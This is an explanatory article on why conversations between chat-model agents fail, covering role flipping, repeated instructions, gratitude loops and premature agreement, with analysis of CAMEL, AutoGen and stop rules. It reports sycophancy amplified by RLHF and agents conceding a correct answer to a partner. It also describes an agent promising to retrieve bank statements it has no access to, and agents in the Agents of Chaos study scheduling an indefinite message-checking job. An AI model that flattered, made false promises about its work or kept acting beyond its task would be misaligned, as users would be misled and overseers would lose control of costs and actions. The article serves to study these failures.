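# Conversational failures between language model agents

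## How chat-tuned models are made to talk to each other, and four ways it goes wrong

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies train some of these models further to answer people as helpful assistants, and since at least 2023 developers have been connecting these assistants to one another. Each assistant in such a system is called an agent. It has a role, a goal and often tools, and it exchanges messages with other agents over many turns without a person taking part. Developers use these systems to write software, negotiate purchases, debate answers to questions and produce conversations for training other models.

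Some of these conversations go wrong in ways that have little to do with the difficulty of the task. One agent starts doing its partner's job, or sends an instruction back to its partner instead of carrying it out. Two agents thank each other until the program cuts them off, or agree on an answer that neither has checked. The cause could be habits from chat training, a limit on what the models can do, or the program that connects them. Most of the relevant measurements come from models from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

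### What chat training adds

A base model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat-tuned model built on the same base, answered in two sentences and stopped.

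Part of the difference is a fixed format, set by a piece of code called a chat template. The template turns a list of messages into one text and gives each message a role. The system prompt comes first and holds the instructions, "user" marks what the person wrote, and "assistant" marks what the model wrote. The template that Lambert walks through raises an error if user and assistant messages don't alternate. It ends by opening a new assistant message, which the model fills until it produces a closing marker, so every call to the model returns an assistant message. The model could close the message immediately and leave it empty, but it has had little practice doing so because its training examples pair questions with answers.

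Trainers then fine-tune the model on example conversations, usually computing the training error on the assistant's messages alone. The user's messages stay in the input as context, but the model isn't corrected for predicting them badly.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each reply a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so only the difference in score matters. The trainers then adjust the chat model to produce replies with high scores. Lambert credits this stage with the warm and engaging manner that people now expect of assistants.

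It can also strengthen *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the speaker it is answering, at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result of the training as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x before the optimisation, π(y|x) is the probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the optimisation. The optimisation multiplies each reply's old probability by a weight that grows with the reply's score. Agreement with a user's false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

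Reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's error above a correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting replies scored higher on most prompts. The researchers then sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the best score. As they sampled more replies, the selected reply agreed with the user's error more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

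OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that, among several other changes, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the reward signals. The company later judged that such feedback can favour agreeable responses, and it began withdrawing the update within days of release.

### Connecting two models

None of this training requires the model to talk to another model. To build a conversation between two agents, a developer writes a system prompt for each and a program that carries messages between them. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for such systems, the first agent sends an opening message and requests a reply. The program adds the message to a stored list, the second agent receives it, and that agent's model generates a reply from the messages so far. The reply is sent back in the same way, and the exchange continues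 until a termination condition, the rule or signal that ends the conversation, takes effect.

The program must assign a role to each message, and the simplest method is to swap the roles. In an invented example, a curator agent directs a writer agent that is drafting museum labels.

| Turn | Text | Role in the curator's input | Role in the writer's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | "You are the curator. Direct the writer." | system | absent |
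| Before the start | "You are the writer. Carry out the curator's instructions." | absent | system |
| Before the start | "Begin." | user | absent |
| 1 | "Write a one-sentence label for the bronze lamp." | assistant | user |
| 2 | "A bronze oil lamp, made in Pompeii around 50 CE." | user | assistant |
| 3 | "Good. Now add the name of its owner." | assistant | user |
| 4 | "The catalogue names no owner. Shall I leave that out?" | user | assistant |

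Each agent has the assistant's role in its own input, and its partner's messages appear where a human user's normally would. This hardly matters for the writer, because its training prepared it to take instructions from a user. It is a bigger problem for the curator, which has to direct the "user" and judge the results even though its training rewarded it for serving the user. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Echoing* that post-training methods aim at human-facing use.

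The program adds the user message "Begin." to get the curator started because many commercial interfaces reject a history that opens with an assistant message. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) lists this filler among the drawbacks of the label swap, since nobody knows how it affects the rest of the conversation. The paper's other concern is that a model may become sycophantic, or too agreeable, if it mistakes its partner for a user.

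Davidson and colleagues consider two alternatives. A developer can paste a transcript of the whole dialogue into a single user message and ask for the next line. That probably weakens the model's tendency to please the user, but writing lines for a script is quite different from what chat training optimises for. Davidson and colleagues instead kept the alternating roles and added a prefix to each incoming message to show that it came from the other agent. A system prompt explained that the user was only relaying the other agent's messages.

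In *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of how ideas spread between agents, messages from other agents also arrive in the user's position, marked with the sender's name, but an agent can reply only by calling a tool that sends a message. It may therefore not reply at all, although the program attaches a reminder of how to do so. By contrast, in early versions of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for agent conversations, an agent replies to every message it receives except a termination message, according to Microsoft's documentation page *autogen.agentchat.conversable_agent*.

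### Four failures

The curator and the writer can illustrate all four failures. In *role flipping*, an agent takes over its partner's role. The writer asks, "Which object should I label next?" and the curator answers, "Here is a label for the coin: a silver denarius of 44 BCE." The curator should have named an object but wrote the label instead. Shekkizhar and colleagues measure a form of role flipping that they call *echoing*.

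A *repeated instruction* is an instruction that an agent restates instead of carrying out. The curator writes, "Cut the lamp label to six words," and the writer replies, "The lamp label should be cut to six words." The writer has stayed on topic and kept its role, but it hasn't shortened the label.

Agents in a *politeness loop* keep exchanging thanks, praise or goodbyes after there is nothing left to do. For example, the curator writes, "Thank you, these labels are excellent," and the writer answers, "Thank you for such clear instructions." One such exchange is ordinary good manners, but it becomes a failure when the agents keep repeating it. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) describes loops of this kind alongside role flipping and repeated instructions.

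*Premature agreement* means that agents settle on a shared answer before checking it or resolving their disagreement. Suppose the curator writes, "I believe the lamp is Greek," and the writer, who has a catalogue entry that places it in Pompeii, replies, "You are right, I will change the label to Greek." Premature agreement is an event in a conversation, and sycophancy, a model's habit of trying to please, is only one possible cause. The writer may instead have lost track of the catalogue entry.

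### Three explanations for one transcript

The first candidate explanation is a *dialogue prior*, a default way of conversing that training has made likely, such as answering every message or agreeing with the other speaker. On this account, the writer gives up Pompeii because the curator's message appears in the user's position, and training rewarded agreement with users. If assistant habits also cause role flipping, the agent that gives the orders should be the one that flips, because its role is further from the assistant role it was trained in.

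*Missing capability* means the model cannot do something the task needs, such as tracking a long conversation, recalling an instruction or judging which answer is right. For example, the writer may have failed to connect the catalogue entry with the lamp under discussion.

*System design* covers everything the developer built around the models. The program may never pass the catalogue entry to the writer. It may accept only a joint answer, with no way to record a disagreement, or require a reply when none is needed. Speech systems give some evidence of that last fault. *People Making Conversation* (2026) tested speech models at points where a speaker had paused and a human listener had stayed silent. Hosted systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI stayed silent at 0 to 2% of these points, because their software requests a response as soon as speech stops. PersonaPlex and Moshi, two models that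 listen and speak at the same time, stayed silent at 22% and 39%, since nothing forces them to answer. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in their training. PersonaPlex and Moshi also had trouble stopping, and were still talking at the 30-second limit in about nine runs out of ten.

The writer would say "You are right, I will change the label to Greek" whether it was sycophantic, confused or uninformed, so a reader can't tell from the transcript alone which explanation is correct. A politeness loop is ambiguous in the same way. The agents may have a habit of answering thanks with thanks, they may fail to register that the work is done, or the program may require an answer to every goodbye.

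The causes can also act together. A dialogue prior does most of its damage where the model's knowledge is weak. Suppose that reward training triples the odds of agreeing with a partner's wrong answer. An undecided model goes from agreeing half the time to agreeing 75% of the time, while a model that was nearly sure of the right answer goes from 1% to about 3%. The same bias in the reward raises the first model's rate by 25 percentage points and the second's by only two. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the model's original probability of agreeing, so it almost vanishes when the model is confident of its own answer.

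Role flipping may have little to do with an agent's training as an assistant. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a base model with no chat training can act as a dialogue agent, given a turn-taking program and an opening text that sets out its character. The opening text is short and the conversation keeps growing, so later messages can extend or overwrite the character. An agent that takes on its partner's role may be doing what any text predictor does with a long conversation.

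### Tests that separate the explanations

Telling the causes apart takes an intervention: change one thing, run the conversation again many times, and count the failures.

If a failure becomes rarer with a stronger model, the weaker model did not necessarily fail because it lacked a capability. The stronger model has usually had different chat training too, and the arithmetic above shows that better knowledge reduces premature agreement even when the bias towards agreeing is unchanged. Giving the same model more time to reason is a cleaner comparison because the weights stay fixed. If the failure persists, a shortage of reasoning is a poor explanation, though the model may still lack something that reasoning does not supply.

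Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on small mazes, both alone and in pairs. A solo agent received two partial maps that together showed the whole maze. In the paired version, two copies of the same model received one map each and had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs. Inability to solve mazes cannot account for that drop, though the comparison is imperfect because the solo agent also had a chance to review its answer. The drop could still reflect limited capability, because cooperation needs skills of its own. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. That looks like a failure to establish common terms, with no obvious role for agreeableness.

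The easiest intervention is an explicit instruction, such as "You are the curator; never write labels yourself". If the role flipping stops, the model was evidently able to keep its role. The instruction may have overridden a default, or it may have made up for a vague original prompt, which is a design fault. If the flipping continues, either the default is too strong for the instruction or the model loses track of the instruction as the conversation grows. Repeating the instruction shortly before the usual point of failure can help distinguish these two causes. If the late reminder works where the opening one did not, recall is the more likely problem.

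The most direct test of the dialogue prior is to train a model for a different role. A trainer can start from the same base model and teach it to write the user's messages, with the assistant's messages as context. If the failure then disappears in an unchanged program, assistant training was probably responsible. The new examples may also have taught the model useful facts or skills, so a fair comparison would give a second copy the same amount of extra training as an assistant. If the failure persists after the change of role, assistant habits are not necessary for it, and the next causes to examine are the program, missing skills, and the drift that Shanahan and colleagues describe.

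The developer can also keep the model unchanged and fix the setup around it by giving the writer the missing catalogue entry. If the writer now defends Pompeii, it had lacked information, and the fault was in the design of the setup. If it still yields, a useful next test is to give it the same entry and question without the curator's opinion. If it then answers correctly, it was deferring to the curator. Otherwise, it could not use the evidence.

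Stop rules need more care. A ten-turn limit cuts a loop short but doesn't reveal its cause, because it ends every conversation at ten turns. Giving agents the option to stop is more informative. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trains models to choose at each turn between a helpful message and a special silent token, and a tool for ending the conversation offers a similar choice. If the thanks stop once agents can stay silent, and the option came without new training, the forced reply was probably keeping them going. If an agent is free to leave, knows how, and still sends another round of thanks, the program's rules are no longer enough to explain the loop. The agent either has a habit of answering or fails to recognise that the work is over, and asking it whether any task is left would help to tell which.

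## CAMEL, 2023: two ChatGPT agents playing user and assistant

Li and colleagues, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, first named these failures together in their paper on CAMEL, a framework in which two chat models work on a task without a person. They built both agents on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that then ran ChatGPT. All the transcripts and failure rates below come from that 2023 model, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. Shekkizhar and colleagues later measured role loss in newer models.

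The aim was to replace the person who normally guides a chatbot. Guiding one takes knowledge, and someone who has never traded shares will struggle to tell a chatbot how to build a trading program. If a second model could play a knowledgeable user, the two models could do the work alone, and their transcripts would serve as training data for other models.

### The set-up

A session starts with a rough idea and two roles. In the paper's running example, the idea is a stock-trading bot, and the roles are a Python programmer and a stock trader. An agent called the task specifier turns the idea into a concrete task, which is to build a bot that looks for positive and negative comments about a share on social media and trades on the results. Li and colleagues added this step because chat agents usually need a concrete task, which a non-expert may find hard to write.

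The other two agents then hold the conversation. The trader is the "AI user" and gives instructions one at a time. The programmer is the "AI assistant" and returns solutions. Both are the same chat-tuned model, and they differ only in their system prompts and their place in the conversation. Let U be the model with the user's prompt and A the model with the assistant's prompt. If Iₜ is the instruction in round t and Sₜ is the solution, the history after round t is

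Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), …, (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

and the next round runs as follows:

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

The user reads the history and writes an instruction. The assistant reads the history and the new instruction and writes a solution. The program then adds both to the history. In the trading example, the trader first asks for the necessary Python libraries. The programmer names three and gives the commands to install them. The trader reads this exchange and asks for the code to import the libraries.

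The history grows with every round, but the system prompts stay the same. The researchers call the method "inception prompting" because all the prompt writing happens before the conversation starts, and the agents then prompt each other. The equations have no step at which an agent can stay silent or leave, so the program needs separate rules for stopping.

To produce conversations in bulk, Li and colleagues had the model invent 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the user and ten tasks for each pair. They named the resulting 25,000 conversations AI Society. A second dataset, Code, contains 50,000 conversations, covering 50 tasks for each combination of 20 programming languages and 50 fields of work.

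### What went wrong

The paper lists role flipping, repeated instructions, "flake replies" and infinite loops of messages.

In its example of role flipping, the user asks for access to a shared folder of translated documents. The assistant replies with an instruction in the user's format, saying that it has received access and asking for the first document to review. The user then takes on the assistant's role, apologising that "as an AI language model" it cannot see the documents and offering advice on grammar and punctuation if the other agent names the second document. The assistant replies with another instruction, so the two agents have swapped roles. The folder never existed, because the agents could only exchange text.

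In the example of a repeated instruction, the user asks for an exercise that helps actors take direction. The assistant announces an exercise, then copies the instruction and its notes word for word.

In a flake reply, the assistant promises to do the task instead of doing it. For example, when the user asks for a script that generates all possible input combinations for an application, the assistant replies only that it will write a script to generate all possible input combinations for the application. This is close to a repeated instruction, since the reply consists of the user's own words with "I will" in front. Li and colleagues also saw agents thank each other or say goodbye indefinitely, sometimes after one of them had said that they were stuck in a loop.

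Some flake replies are plainly caused by the system's design. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) reprints a CAMEL conversation between an accountant and an actor who is helping with the books. The accountant asks for three months of bank statements, and the actor promises to retrieve them "in a secure manner", even though its system prompt required it to refuse honestly when it could not carry out an instruction. The agent playing the actor has no tools and no access to a bank, so it can only promise or refuse.

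Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with calendars. The user asks the assistant to book a meeting, and the assistant asks for access to the user's calendar. The user has no calendar and says so, and the agents lose track of the task. The researchers suggest giving the agents real tools.

A lack of tools doesn't explain why the assistant didn't write the script, since writing it required only text. A general inability to program doesn't explain it either, because gpt-3.5-turbo solved 69% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of short programs, at the first attempt. The application may have been too poorly defined for anyone to write the script, but then it would have been useful for the assistant to ask for clarification.

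Despite these failures, the conversations often produced something useful. For 100 AI Society tasks, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the agents' conversation into a single solution, then asked people to compare it with a one-shot answer from gpt-3.5-turbo. The conversation's solution won 76% of the 453 votes, the one-shot answer won 10%, and the rest were draws. The condensing step would have removed any thanks and false starts, and the researchers acknowledge that human judges may favour longer answers. The result is therefore evidence that the conversations had useful content, but it is little evidence of how well the agents conducted them.

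### The inception prompt

CAMEL addressed these failures mostly through the wording of its prompts. Each agent's system prompt is written in its partner's voice, so the programmer's prompt calls the programmer "you" and the trader "I". The main clauses and their purposes are listed below.

| Clause | Whose prompt | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Assistant | Role flipping |
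| "Never flip roles! You will always instruct me." | User | Role flipping |
| Begin with "Solution:" and give specific answers with examples | Assistant | Flake replies and departures from the format |
| End with "Next request." | Assistant | A conversation that stalls |
| Decline honestly when unable to carry out an instruction | Assistant | False, harmful or illegal answers |
| Write "Instruction:" and then "Input:" | User | Messages that don't fit the format of training data |
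| When the task is complete, reply with one agreed word only | User | Endless thanks and goodbyes |
| Never use that word before the task is solved | User | Stopping too soon |

Li and colleagues also print a longer, stricter version of the assistant's prompt for both AI Society and Code. It bans questions, because they found that an assistant's questions can contribute to role flipping. It also bans "a flake solution" and requires the simple present tense, which incidentally rules out "I will". Neither version explicitly forbids repeating the instruction. The closest clause is the demand for a specific solution.

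### How the conversations ended

The program enforced some of these rules itself. It ended a conversation when any of five things happened:

- The user gave no instruction for three rounds.
- The assistant gave the user an instruction.
- The user sent the agreed word for a finished task.
- Either agent reached the model's limit on the length of text.
- The conversation reached 40 messages.

The message cap was there to control costs. Each call to the model includes the whole history, so the total cost grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

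AI Society conversations most often ended because the assistant gave an instruction, which the opening of its prompt had told it never to do. Code conversations most often ended at the length limit, since programs take up a lot of text. Few conversations in either dataset reached 40 messages. Li and colleagues discuss how these causes rank but don't quote percentages.

Some of those conversations may really have ended because the assistant repeated an instruction. If the program recognised an instruction by the label "Instruction:", the assistant that copied out the acting exercise would have triggered the same rule.

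When Li and colleagues removed the prompt's requirements that the assistant begin with "Solution:" and end with "Next request.", considerably more conversations ended with the agreed word, and fewer ended with an instruction from the assistant. This suggests that the requirements caused part of the trouble. A likely reason is that "Next request." makes the assistant, which is supposed to follow, prompt the user for more work at every turn, even when the task is finished. The researchers removed both requirements together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered.

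Flake replies became more common without the two requirements. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers counted messages that start with "I will", while the actor's promise about the bank statements started with "Solution: I will". Unless they removed the label before counting, they would have missed such promises under the original prompt. But the label can't account for everything, because flake replies again became more common in another experiment that kept the original format and gave both agents a list of subtasks in advance. More conversations again ended with the agreed word, too.

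The failures occurred often enough for the designers to write these rules against them. The paper doesn't compare runs with and without the rules, so it doesn't show how often the model would fail without them. Not all of the rules point to habits from chat training.

The agreed word for a finished task fits the idea of a dialogue prior well, since it gives the user something to send other than another goodbye. Flake replies fit less well, since chat training should reward an assistant for doing the work rather than promising it. They may come from the role-play instead. If an accountant asked an actor for bank statements, the actor would naturally say "I will get them", and a text predictor playing the actor may write the same line. Assistant habits also don't obviously explain the most common ending in AI Society, in which the assistant gives its user orders, because that departs from its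 training too.

CAMEL-AI, the project that maintains the framework, still lists the ban on flipping roles, the "Solution:" opening and the "Next request." closing in its documentation. It also advises developers to watch for infinite loops. Developers may keep such safeguards whether or not newer models need them, so the documentation is weak evidence that today's models still fail in these ways.

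### When roles flip, and why

Das and colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied role flipping in the AI Society dataset as part of a wider comparison of human and machine-written data. The dataset came from the same gpt-3.5-turbo agents, so their results do not test the finding on a second model.

They used CAMEL's fixed format to find the flips. A user message labeled "Solution:" counted as a flip, as did an assistant message labeled "Instruction:", but a message with both labels did not. A message with neither label counted as an "interruption" and was often an apology or unhelpful praise.

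By this measure, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip, or about 735 of the 25,000, and the agent that flipped was always the user. CAMEL ended a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction, which was the most common ending in the dataset. Das and colleagues most likely found no flips by the assistant because the program had left the offending messages out of the stored conversations. If so, the 2.94% covers only flips by the user, and the lack of assistant flips is not strong support for a dialogue prior, which predicts that the agent giving the orders will slip back into the assistant's role.

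It probably misses some of those too. In the shared folder example, the user apologised as an AI language model and offered advice on grammar. The user was acting as the assistant, but the message has no "Solution:" label, so it would count as an interruption.

Flips rarely occurred in the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset. Das and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble following its initial guidelines as a conversation goes on.

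The difference in length is weak evidence for this. A longer conversation offers more chances to flip, so flipped conversations would be longer than average even if the risk per message never changed. If that risk were small and constant, their average length would be the overall mean plus the variance divided by the mean. A variance of about 82, or a standard deviation of about nine messages, would raise the average from 14.4 to 20.1. That much variation is plausible for conversations that could run to 40 messages.

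A constant risk explains less well why the flips start late. An average conversation has about seven user messages, and the first comes before there is any solution to copy. If the risk were the same at each of the others, the second and third messages would account for nearly a third of the flips. Das and colleagues found few flips that early, so the risk seems to rise as the conversation goes on.

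Besides forgetting the prompt, interruptions may also lead the user agent to flip roles. Interruptions occurred in 26% of conversations, and 8.2% of those conversations contained a flip. These figures imply a rate of only about 1.1% in conversations without an interruption. When a conversation had both, the interruption came first 89% of the time. Das and colleagues suggest that a confusing reply from the assistant may set off the user's flip, although longer conversations would also tend to contain more interruptions and more flips.

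The accountant's conversation shows how this can happen. After six orderly messages, the accountant apologised for an error and asked the actor to repeat the last instruction. The actor again told it to enter the expenses into the accounting software. The accountant answered with a solution, promising to enter the expenses itself, and the actor replied, "Next request, please." Chat training teaches models to respond to the latest instruction, so this flip fits a dialogue prior. The flip also required some confusion, and the accountant copied most of its answer from what the actor had written three messages earlier.

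A second transcript fits the dialogue prior less well. A social media manager, as the user, and a zoologist, as the assistant, were working on a question-and-answer session about animals. The zoologist suggested three guest speakers. In the fifth message, unusually early, the manager repeated the zoologist's whole answer word for word, including "Next request." Nothing had interrupted the conversation, and the zoologist had given no instruction that the manager could have been trying to obey. This looks more like a text predictor copying a pattern from its context than an assistant trying to help. The zoologist moved on to the next part of the task unasked, and the manager then resumed its role with a normal instruction.

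The rate of flipping differed by up to a factor of ten between some of the user's occupations, such as web developer and accountant, which complicates both explanations. The user had each occupation in 500 conversations, so an average occupation would have about 15 flips. If all 50 occupations had the same underlying rate, chance would typically give the highest about three times as many flips as the lowest, which is too small a difference to explain a tenfold gap. Das and colleagues report that neither conversation length nor perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, accounts for the gap. They suspect that the model handles some occupations worse than others.

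If flips happened only because the model forgot its prompt over time or had a general habit of acting as an assistant, conversations of similar length should carry a similar risk whatever the occupation. Something about particular jobs, or the tasks the model invented for them, must make a flip more likely.

The late start still favours Das and colleagues' explanation, and the accountant's transcript suggests that assistant habits can take over once a conversation has gone wrong. The dataset can't show how much each contributes, because CAMEL stated the role rules only at the start, so the effect of a later reminder can't be measured.

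## AutoGen's gratitude loop and conversations that do not end

The endless thanks that Li and colleagues saw in CAMEL also appeared in AutoGen with the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo. The FAQ for AG2, which continues the AutoGen project, describes agents that complete a task and then keep congratulating and thanking each other. AG2 calls this a "gratitude loop".

AG2 attributes the loop to a limitation of gpt-3.5-turbo, which by its account fails to follow the instruction to end the conversation once the task is complete. It adds that GPT-4 "has no problem remembering instructions". The limitation inconveniences developers who want to test an idea on a cheap model before paying for a better one.

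The suggested workaround is to end the opening request with a notice telling the agent to show no appreciation and say only what is necessary. If "Thank you" or "You're welcome" comes up anyway, the agent should say TERMINATE, which signals the end of the conversation, and send nothing more. AG2 estimates that this works around 90% of the time, but doesn't give a number of test conversations. It says the model still sometimes fails to follow the instructions.

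The notice's success raises some doubt about the diagnosis. An agent has to understand the work to judge whether a task is complete, but not to spot the words "thank you". The notice may therefore help by replacing a judgement with an obvious cue, in which case the model's difficulty was more in recognising when to stop than in remembering that it should. But the notice also repeats the instruction to stop and bans the thanks, and AG2 doesn't report trying these parts separately. Whichever part helped, gpt-3.5-turbo could usually stop when it had the right instruction.

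If AG2's figure means that about one conversation in ten never stops, the failures must cluster, so that an agent that has ignored the notice once is likely to ignore it again. If each exchange of thanks instead had an independent 90% chance of ending the conversation, only one conversation in 1,000 would continue past three exchanges, and hardly anyone would see a loop. A text predictor might well produce clustered failures, because after a few rounds its input contains several examples of thanks answered with thanks and no example of a conversation ending.

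### How the loop keeps going

Suppose the writer agent has delivered the last museum label, and the curator replies, "Thank you, the labels are excellent." The task is done, but the writer's model still has to produce a message, probably something like "You're welcome, it was a pleasure to work with you." The curator's model then has to reply to that, and it responds with another compliment.

The program checks each incoming message for the stop signal before it requests a reply. "You're welcome" doesn't contain the signal, so the program requests another reply. The loop continues because the agents are polite, the program requires a reply to every message that lacks the signal, and neither agent sends it. AG2's notice addresses the politeness and the missing signal, but the program still requires replies, so the loop can return whenever the model doesn't follow the notice.

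As in CAMEL, resending the history makes a long conversation use many tokens (words or parts of words), even when the messages are short. If two agents exchange 100 messages of 50 tokens each, they write 5,000 tokens, but their models read about 250,000.

### How people end a conversation

People have a version of the same problem, which the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks described in *Opening up Closings* (1973), working from recordings of everyday talk. Whenever one speaker finishes, it becomes someone else's turn, and Schegloff and Sacks point out that this rule would produce turns indefinitely. A speaker can't end the conversation by just falling silent, because the other person may take the silence for anger or rudeness.

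People end a conversation in several steps. One speaker says something like "O.K." or "We-ell", which uses up a turn without adding to the topic. The other speaker can then bring up anything that hasn't been mentioned. If they also pass, with another "O.K.", the closing can begin. The two then exchange goodbyes, after which neither is expected to reply. Two goodbyes are needed because one speaker is only proposing to end the conversation, and the other has to show that they have understood and agree.

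In one of their transcripts, Theresa remarks that things always work out for the best. Dorrinne answers "Oh certainly" and then "Alright Tess". Theresa says "Okay", and they finish with "G'bye" and "Goodnight". The proverb helps end the conversation because it is easy to agree with and leaves little to add.

Two agents in a gratitude loop go through most of these steps. An agent that says thanks without raising new business is passing, and so is the agent that answers it. They may even say goodbye to each other. But they lack the final step, in which the second goodbye cancels the duty to reply. In a program like AutoGen's, the second goodbye is another message that needs an answer, unless it contains the stop signal. The failure is therefore partly due to the system's design and partly due to the agents, which had a word that would have ended the conversation and didn't use it.

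The same study shows why "thank you" is a risky stop signal. Schegloff and Sacks list "thank you" and "you're welcome" among the phrases that can end a conversation, but people also use them mid-conversation. If the curator writes, "Thank you. Now add the date," a writer that followed AG2's notice literally would reply TERMINATE and leave out the date. The ban on appreciation reduces this risk by making thanks rarer in the middle of a task.

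Agents may also have trouble telling how far a conversation has progressed. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) describes agents that acted out scenes such as a hotel check-in and a business lunch. In two conditions, the researchers removed the software that tracked the scene's stages. The agents still spoke fluently, but all six runs in each condition had major failures, such as missing steps or a missing ending. In one run, a receptionist greeted a guest and said he would check the reservation, and the scene ended with no payment and no key. At the lunches, the agents often negotiated for so long that they ordered late or never got to the bill.

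The researchers think the model probably knows how a restaurant visit goes but doesn't reliably use that knowledge without a reminder. Poor tracking of what remains to be done could explain both why many of these scenes stopped too early and why a gratitude loop goes on too long.

### What turn limits and stop words can fix

The AutoGen framework gives developers several ways to end a conversation. Microsoft's tutorial *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* demonstrates them with two GPT-4 agents playing comedians, Cathy and Joe. Joe asks Cathy for a joke, and the tutorial shows how far the conversation gets under different stop rules.

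| Mechanism | When it takes effect | What it cures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit for a pair or a group | After a fixed number of turns | Unlimited cost | Agents can fill the spare turns with thanks, and long tasks may end unfinished |
| Reply limit for one agent | After too many automatic replies to the same sender | Unlimited cost when no person is watching | The same, and the count can restart when a person steps in |
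| Stop word | When an agent receives a message with the agreed word | Wasted turns after the task | The loop continues if nobody sends the word |
| Custom condition | When an incoming message passes a test that the developer wrote | Loops that the test can recognise | A poor test misses loops or ends useful conversations |

A message limit stops the loop but doesn't change the agents' tendency to keep replying. If two agents have a limit of 40 messages and finish their work in 12, they can fill the other 28 with compliments. Lowering the limit to 15 would save money on this task but cut off a later one that needs 20. If the transcripts are meant as training data, the compliments will be included.

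Stop words prevent those extra turns, but they can also end a conversation too early. In the tutorial, Joe's program looks for "good bye" in the messages Joe receives. Joe asks Cathy to tell a joke and then say GOOD BYE, she does, and the conversation ends. If Cathy's program had run the same check, Joe's request would have ended the conversation before the joke, because it contains the same words. AG2's notice could also end a conversation early because it contains the word TERMINATE, so a developer who uses it needs a stricter check than a search for that word anywhere in a message.

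A custom condition could recognise the thanks directly, without depending on the model to send a signal. It could also copy the way people close a conversation, with an "O.K." from each side, and stop after two messages in a row that contain no question, instruction or new result. One empty message shouldn't be enough, because the other agent may still have something to add. Deciding which messages are empty is hard, because a list of polite phrases will misclassify some of them and a second model that reads every message adds to the cost.

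These settings may also vary with the amount of human supervision. In AutoGen, a stop condition ends the conversation immediately only if the developer has ruled out human input. Otherwise, a person may get a chance to continue it.

Developers don't always apply the limits correctly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches agents' code for loops that can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 public projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand. The confirmed loops were in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the total, but the true share could be higher because the program may have missed some.

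In one of the confirmed cases, a program let a model search the web and called the model again after each search, with a longer history each time. This loop continued for as long as the model output another search request. The code contained a command to break out of a loop, but it applied only to a smaller loop inside the main one. The model would normally stop requesting searches at some point, but nothing forced it to. A stop word has the same weakness, since it works only if the model outputs it.

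Hou and colleagues left out conversations that merely make no progress, because nobody can find those by reading code alone. Their count is therefore a poor measure of how common gratitude loops are. It does show that a program can lack a working limit even when its framework provides one.

### Newer models that kept talking

AG2 claims only that GPT-4 remembers an instruction to stop. That doesn't mean stronger models never get into loops, and the comedian example gives a reason to doubt that. Joe asks for one joke, and Cathy tells it in her first reply. Both agents then carry on until they reach the limit, usually praising the last joke before telling the next one. They had no instruction to forget, because nobody told them when to stop. The role of a comedian in a duo also gives GPT-4 a reason to continue, so the example shows only that the model doesn't end every conversation as soon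 as it has met the opening request.

Later models have kept conversations going for much longer. The longest case is the least informative about their habits because the loop was deliberate. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to create one between Ash and Flux, two agents running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A participant who owned neither agent told both to answer each other's messages on the chat service Discord with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During it, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

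The agents were following instructions. A follow-up question calls for an answer, so every message gave the partner a reason to write another. The case is therefore weak evidence about dialogue training, though it does show that neither the agents nor the program stopped a pointless task. The waste was modest, at fewer than 7,000 tokens a day.

The researchers had the idea after an earlier incident in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. It later emerged that a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more, which shows that an apparent loop between agents may involve a person.

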